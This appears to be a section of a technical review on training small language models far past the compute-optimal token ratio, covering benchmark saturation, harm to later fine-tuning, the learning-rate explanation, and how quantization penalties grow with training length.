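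Hugging Face deliberately raised its ratios of training tokens to parameters. Its model pages, *SmolLM2-135M* and *SmolLM2-360M*, give the token counts for SmolLM2. For the first generation, the forum user sirus, in *Training time*, quotes the company's figure of 600 billion tokens for the 135-million-parameter model, and the newsletter Turing Post gives the same figure for the 360-million-parameter model. A Hugging Face researcher replied to sirus that the smaller model took around one day to train on 64 GPUs. Training a model this small thousands of tokens per parameter past the optimum therefore takes little compute.

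Lifetime compute or cost alone would justify these ratios only for heavily used models. By the Besiroglu refit and Sardana's condition, 2 trillion training tokens minimise total compute for a 135-million-parameter model if it later processes about 56 trillion tokens. With Sardana's dollar costs, the model would need to process only about 4 trillion tokens, or some 14 billion requests. Both estimates extrapolate the refit beyond its data. Hugging Face counted 2.55 million downloads of SmolLM2-135M in one month, so heavy use is possible, but most of it would run on other people's machines.

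### Whether scores keep rising

The Pythia checkpoints, copies of each model saved during training, show how benchmark scores changed as the ratio of training tokens to parameters rose. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest Pythia models with nine new random seeds each, for ten runs per size, and tested them on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On four, every model did no better than chance. On the others, accuracy rose mostly after the first 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, it fell for every size except 410 million parameters, and most for the smallest models.

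Each training step uses 2.1 million tokens, so scores start to drop somewhere between 21 and 210 billion tokens. That is 1,500 to 15,000 tokens per parameter for the 14-million-parameter model, 300 to 3,000 for the 70-million one, and 130 to 1,300 for the 160-million one. The ratio at which scores start to drop therefore differs with model size.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, call this late drop, followed by a plateau, "saturation", and trace it to the model's width, which is the length of the vector the output layer uses to score every vocabulary entry. If that vector has 512 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, the model can produce only a limited range of score patterns, too narrow to fit real text. They found that models with widths under 1,000 tend to develop degenerate internal representations late in training, and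 that their test results get worse. The Pythia data fit this explanation. The 160-million-parameter model, with a width of 768, lost accuracy, while the 410-million-parameter model, with a width of 1,024, did not.

Sardana's 151-million-parameter model does not fit as well, because it also has a width of 768, yet its average score kept rising up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The two results may be compatible, because each of Sardana's points is a finished run, while the Pythia checkpoints come from the middle of a run, when the learning rate is still high. The teams also used different text, tasks and optimisers, so width may matter only in some setups.

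Hugging Face's own scores show the effect of increasing training from 600 billion tokens to 2 or 4 trillion. Each score is the percentage of correct answers before any fine-tuning.

| Test | 135M, 600 billion | 135M, 2 trillion | 360M, 600 billion | 360M, 4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.2 | 42.1 | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| ARC | 42.4 | 43.9 | 50.1 | 53.0 |
| PIQA | 68.4 | 68.4 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
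| MMLU | 30.2 | 31.5 | 34.4 | 35.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 32.7 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| TriviaQA | 4.3 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| WinoGrande | 51.3 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 34.0 | 34.6 | 37.2 | 37.4 |
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The smaller model gained 0.6 points on average from 3.3 times as much text. The larger one gained 2.1 points from 6.7 times as much, or about twice as many points per doubling of text. This agrees with Videau and colleagues' finding that larger models mostly gain more from extra text. The support is weak because the company also changed the text between the two generations, and over a third of the larger model's gain comes from TriviaQA.

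Banaxi, in *Extreme Overtraining in Tiny Language Models*, trained a model with 0.9 million parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Its combined benchmark score peaked at 4.55 after 20 billion tokens, or about 22,000 per parameter, and had fallen by 27% at 180 billion. This was a single experiment on a model with a vocabulary of just 384 tokens, so the result may not apply to models a hundred times larger. The developer Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, tested whether overtraining could explain why OpenAI's model outperformed a home-trained one, and found that it helped little, if at all.

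### Why releases are weak evidence about the optimum

The makers of small models do not compare them with larger models trained on the same compute. Training SmolLM2-135M took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOPs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a 3.7-billion-parameter model on 73 billion tokens. The Besiroglu refit predicts a loss of 2.27 nats for that model and 2.60 for SmolLM2-135M. Hugging Face chose the size first, so the ratio of tokens to parameters reflects how much training it thought worthwhile for a 135-million-parameter model.

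The training data usually changes along with the ratio of tokens to parameters. Ben Allal and colleagues changed the recipe of their 1.7-billion-parameter model for the two smaller ones. They retested data mixtures at the planned training length, removed the web pages that a quality filter scored lowest, and used one mixture throughout instead of four stages. The larger model's average mathematics score rose from 3.2 to 7.3 between 6 and 10 trillion tokens, then to 22.1 in the last trillion, when the team added its best mathematical text and lowered the learning rate. Plotting that score against tokens per parameter would overstate the effect of training length, because the gain came mostly from the new data and lower learning rate.

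Comparisons between companies have the same problem. SmolLM2-360M answered 16.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5-0.5B. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, SmolLM2 scored 3.2% and Qwen scored 33.4%. Such large differences in opposite directions probably reflect what each company put in its training text.

Some small models do not start from random weights. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by cutting down an 8-billion-parameter model, then training it on 9 trillion tokens to imitate a stronger model, a method called distillation. Its ratio of roughly 9,000 tokens per parameter excludes the text used to train the original model. Small models also differ in architecture and optimiser. Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon-H1-Tiny* (2026) credits the results of its models, which have at most 100 million parameters, to architecture choices, new optimisation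 algorithms and data strategies.

Pythia avoids most of these problems, since its models share their training text, batch size and basic design. But no two finished models used the same compute, and comparing a finished small model with a half-trained larger one would disadvantage the larger one, because its learning rate has not come down yet. The early checkpoints don't help either. At 2.1 million tokens per step, the 70-million-parameter model reached 20 tokens per parameter after about 670 steps, and van der Wal's team found that the Pythia models start to answer better than chance only at around step 1,000.

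## What overtraining can cost after pretraining

Scaling laws predict a model's loss at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from general text. Most people never use the model in that form, because developers usually fine-tune it first, training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset such as example conversations. Many developers also round its weights to fewer bits so that it fits on a cheaper device. Both steps can do more damage to a model that has been pretrained for longer.

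This harm is consistent with the predicted optimum for pretraining loss. In the two main studies, the pretrained models kept improving with more text, as the scaling laws predict, and the best way to split a fixed amount of compute stayed the same. But training a small model far past the optimum can lower its pretraining loss and still make the finished model worse.

### Fine-tuning OLMo-1B at different stages

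In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints saved at different points in the pretraining of three open models, OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber-7B. They trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, using the Anthropic-HH and TULU datasets, or to answer questions about images, using LLaVA. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

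OLMo-1B improved steadily throughout pretraining on 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the final checkpoint did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, scoring up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. It scored about the same as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no benefit after this fine-tuning.

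When models were fine-tuned on images, longer pretraining kept raising their scores on image questions but also made them lose more of their other skills. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, this loss was so large that models pretrained for longer scored worse after fine-tuning.

The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. If the onset depends on this ratio, the larger model would not start to decline until about 17 trillion tokens, while SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-360M, at more than 10,000 tokens per parameter, would be well past that point.

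Springer and colleagues point out a weakness in the comparison. All the copies come from one run in which the learning rate kept falling, so the later copies had both seen more text and trained at a lower rate.

### Controlled runs with 15 to 90 million parameters

To remove that difference, the team trained its own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, decaying the learning rate to zero over each run. Most of the reported results are for a 30-million-parameter model, trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. The team measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on the kind of web text used in pretraining. If perplexity rises after fine-tuning, the model has forgotten some of what it learned in pretraining.

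They first added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning them. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more tokens, an effect the team calls progressive sensitivity. As pretraining continued, perplexity after adding noise first fell, because the model improved faster than the damage from noise grew, and then rose once the damage began to grow faster. With more noise, the rise began after fewer tokens.

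The team also worked out why this happens in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss. It also gives the noise something new to damage, which adds 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. The loss after noise therefore changes by at least

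(2dγ² − σ) × σ.

Learning strong features improves the noisy network, but once σ falls below 2dγ², each new feature makes it worse. Language models are not linear networks, so this illustrates a possible mechanism but cannot predict when further pretraining starts to hurt them.

Fine-tuning gave the same U-shaped curves when every model used the same learning rate, and higher rates made the turn come earlier. Developers normally tune the rate, so the team then chose the best one for each model and dataset. Tuning helped on some of the six datasets. Perplexity on web text still eventually rose for models fine-tuned on math problems, Python code, film reviews or RTE, a test of logical inference. With extensive pretraining, perplexity on the fine-tuning task itself also got worse for RTE and for TREC, a question-sorting task. Only the dataset of questions about social situations showed neither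 effect. A learning rate below the best one delayed the forgetting but made the model worse at its new task.

These runs are the best evidence that the effect exists well below one billion parameters. But they measure perplexity, and a rise in perplexity does not show how much worse a chatbot or classifier would be in practice.

Roberts and colleagues found that their small overtrained models kept their advantage after fine-tuning. The team used one learning rate for every model, the setting in which Springer's team found harm from overtraining most consistently. But the smaller models were allowed more attempts at each question, and the models were tested only on the skill being taught, so the tests would not have shown whether they forgot other skills.

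### Whether the learning rate is to blame

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) give the main reply in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They accept that later checkpoints forget more but argue that the damage comes mostly from lowering the learning rate during pretraining, and much less from the number of tokens.

The argument rests on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. Earlier work on simpler networks found that sharpness tends to increase during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Halving the learning rate doubles that value. Since nearly all language models finish pretraining at a very low learning rate, they may end up in a sharp region where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot.

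Measuring sharpness directly in a large model takes too much computation, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. They checked this method on a 14-million-parameter model. Their method is similar to Springer's noise test, so the two teams probably measured much the same thing.

The most informative case was SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only at the end. Its estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, even as the token count grew, and then jumped when the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the token count were the direct cause, both should have risen steadily.

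This does not fully explain Springer's controlled runs, where the learning rate always fell to zero but the models trained for longer were still more sensitive. A longer run spends more steps at each low rate, which might give sharpness more time to rise. That would reconcile the two results, but neither team tested it.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and most of their models had between one and three billion parameters. They mainly measured how much a model's score dropped during fine-tuning. A later checkpoint can drop more and still finish ahead if it started high enough, so their results support the claim that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to fine-tuning better than the claim that it makes the fine-tuned model worse.

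If that explanation is right, developers can avoid some of the harm without training on less text by fine-tuning with the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns the new task. In tests on four models of about one billion parameters, a low rate preserved more general ability than a high one, even when both reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. This is because doubling the size of a step roughly doubles how far the model's internal representations move but less than doubles the drop in loss, so many small steps can reach the same loss while moving the representations less.

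The other remedy is to keep sharpness down during pretraining by using a higher learning rate and shortening or skipping learning-rate decay. Rofin and colleagues cite 2026 work by Watts and colleagues in which controlling sharpness during pretraining reduced later forgetting. This may raise the pretraining loss, since Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay to the length of each run lowered it.

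### Tool use in a 42-million-parameter model

A much smaller experiment seems to show harm at ratios that hardly count as overtraining. *VectraYX-Nano* (Santillana, 2026) describes a 42-million-parameter model that answers questions about computer security in Spanish and can call external tools, such as a database of known software flaws. The released version trained on about 850 million tokens, or 20 per parameter, and averaged 0.230 over four random seeds on a test of choosing the right tool.

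Santillana then extended pretraining to about 1.7 billion tokens, or 40 per parameter. The score on a separate benchmark of 500 questions rose slightly, from 0.332 to 0.341, and the model conversed as well as before. The tool score fell to zero with every fine-tuning recipe except one, which used six passes through a curated dataset and reached 0.160. Santillana suggests that longer pretraining had fixed the weights in place and made tool use harder to learn.

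This is weak evidence that overtraining was responsible. Each of the longer runs used a single seed. The corpus had only 170 million tokens, so the longest pretraining run went through it about ten times, and repetition, rather than a high ratio, may have harmed the model. That run's 40 tokens per parameter was also far below the range that Springer's team tested, which began at about 130 for the 30-million-parameter model.

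Even without extra pretraining, earlier versions of the model scored zero on tool use until Santillana raised the share of tool-use examples in the fine-tuning data to 1 for every 21 others. Because the score depends so heavily on the fine-tuning data, it is hard to isolate the effect of pretraining length from this score.

The paper's accounting is unclear too. It describes 850 million tokens, or 20 per parameter, as about half the compute-optimal amount, but 20 per parameter is the Hoffmann ratio. The training steps it lists for an earlier version add up to about 460 million tokens, or 11 per parameter.

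### Rounding the weights to fewer bits

Developers usually train a model with 16 bits per weight and may then round each weight to 8, 4 or fewer bits, a step called quantization. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Small models are often meant for phones and other cheap devices, so they are especially likely to be quantized.

In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) measured how much rounding a model's weights after training increases its loss. They trained models of 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The smallest model reached nearly 900 tokens per parameter. They rounded the weights with GPTQ, which adjusts the rounding to limit its effect on the model's outputs.

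The added loss grew with the number of training tokens at every model size. The team described it with the formula

δ = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59),

where P is the number of bits after rounding, D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. The formula fitted the measurements closely, with an R² of 0.97. By these exponents, ten times as many tokens make the rounding penalty about 3.2 times larger, and each bit removed makes it about 5.4 times larger.

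Kumar and colleagues describe the penalty as roughly a function of the ratio of tokens to parameters, but the exponents on tokens and parameters differ. A model ten times larger has a penalty about 1.5 times larger at the same ratio, though a smaller one at the same number of tokens.

Training a model of fixed size on more text lowers the data penalty, B/D^β, and raises the rounding penalty. The table shows this for a 100-million-parameter model rounded to 4 bits, calculated with the team's published constants. Losses are in nats.

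| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Data penalty | Rounding penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 25 | 0.390 | 0.007 | 0.397 |
| 25 billion | 250 | 0.124 | 0.023 | 0.147 |
| 250 billion | 2,500 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.112 |
| 2.5 trillion | 25,000 | 0.013 | 0.233 | 0.246 |

Near the compute-optimal ratio, the rounding penalty is negligible, so it gives no reason to move the optimum. When training is extended from 250 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens, the unrounded model's loss falls by 0.027 nats, but the 4-bit copy's loss rises by 0.134 nats.

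The turning point is where one more token raises the rounding penalty by as much as it lowers the data penalty. Setting the two rates of change equal gives the critical number of tokens,

D = (βB × N^0.34 × e^(P/0.59) / 0.51C)^(1/(0.51 + β)).

For the 100-million-parameter model, this is about 25 billion tokens at 3 bits, 130 billion at 4 bits and 720 billion at 5 bits. At 8 bits it is above 100 trillion, more text than any developer would use for a model of this size. By the same estimate, a 4-bit copy of a model like SmolLM2-135M, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would have been better if training had stopped less than a tenth of the way through.

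These thresholds are rough. The team's fits included offsets that its formulas leave out, and these could change the rounding penalties and critical token counts by a factor of about three. The experiments also did not reach ratios in the thousands. They did show the rise in loss in the 30-million-parameter model at the highest ratios. For that model, the same calculation puts the 3-bit turning point at about 16 billion tokens, within the tested range.

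The problem remained when the team switched to AWQ, another widely used rounding method, or to simple rounding to the nearest value. It also appeared in a 30-million-parameter model whose learning rate fell linearly instead of along a cosine curve. The team measured only loss, not how rounding affected benchmark scores.

Kumar and colleagues also calculated the best design for a developer who cares only about the compute needed to run the model, which they took to be proportional to N × P. Even when training compute is ignored, the best number of training tokens is finite, because the rounding penalty eventually outweighs the gain from more text. Sardana's calculation of lifetime compute leaves out this penalty, so it can recommend too much training for models that developers will round to 4 bits or fewer.

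The effect of rounding may be harder to predict in practice than a single formula suggests. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling laws for post-training quantized large language models* that developers often have to check the quality of a rounded model case by case. They tested several model families with many number formats and identified factors that help predict that quality. These factors describe the shape of the loss around the trained weights, as sharpness does. Rofin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which rounding errors grew as the learning rate fell, so decaying the learning rate more gently might help with rounding as well as with fine-tuning.

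The simplest way to avoid the harm is to keep more bits, since under this law the penalty at 8 bits is about 900 times smaller than at 4. Developers who need 4 bits can round the weights during training, so the model learns to work with coarse values. In Kumar's runs, models trained at low precision degraded less from further rounding, and a model used at its training precision has no rounding penalty.

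That remedy has a drawback, because low-precision weights make a model behave as if it had fewer parameters. Kumar and colleagues found that adding bits to the weights helped a great deal at low precision but little above about 6 or 7 bits. They fitted this part of their scaling law to experiments with integer weights. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the law's predictions differ significantly from measured losses when models train with low-precision floating-point numbers, which are more common in practice. A developer who plans to train a small model in low precision should therefore measure the loss in a trial run first.
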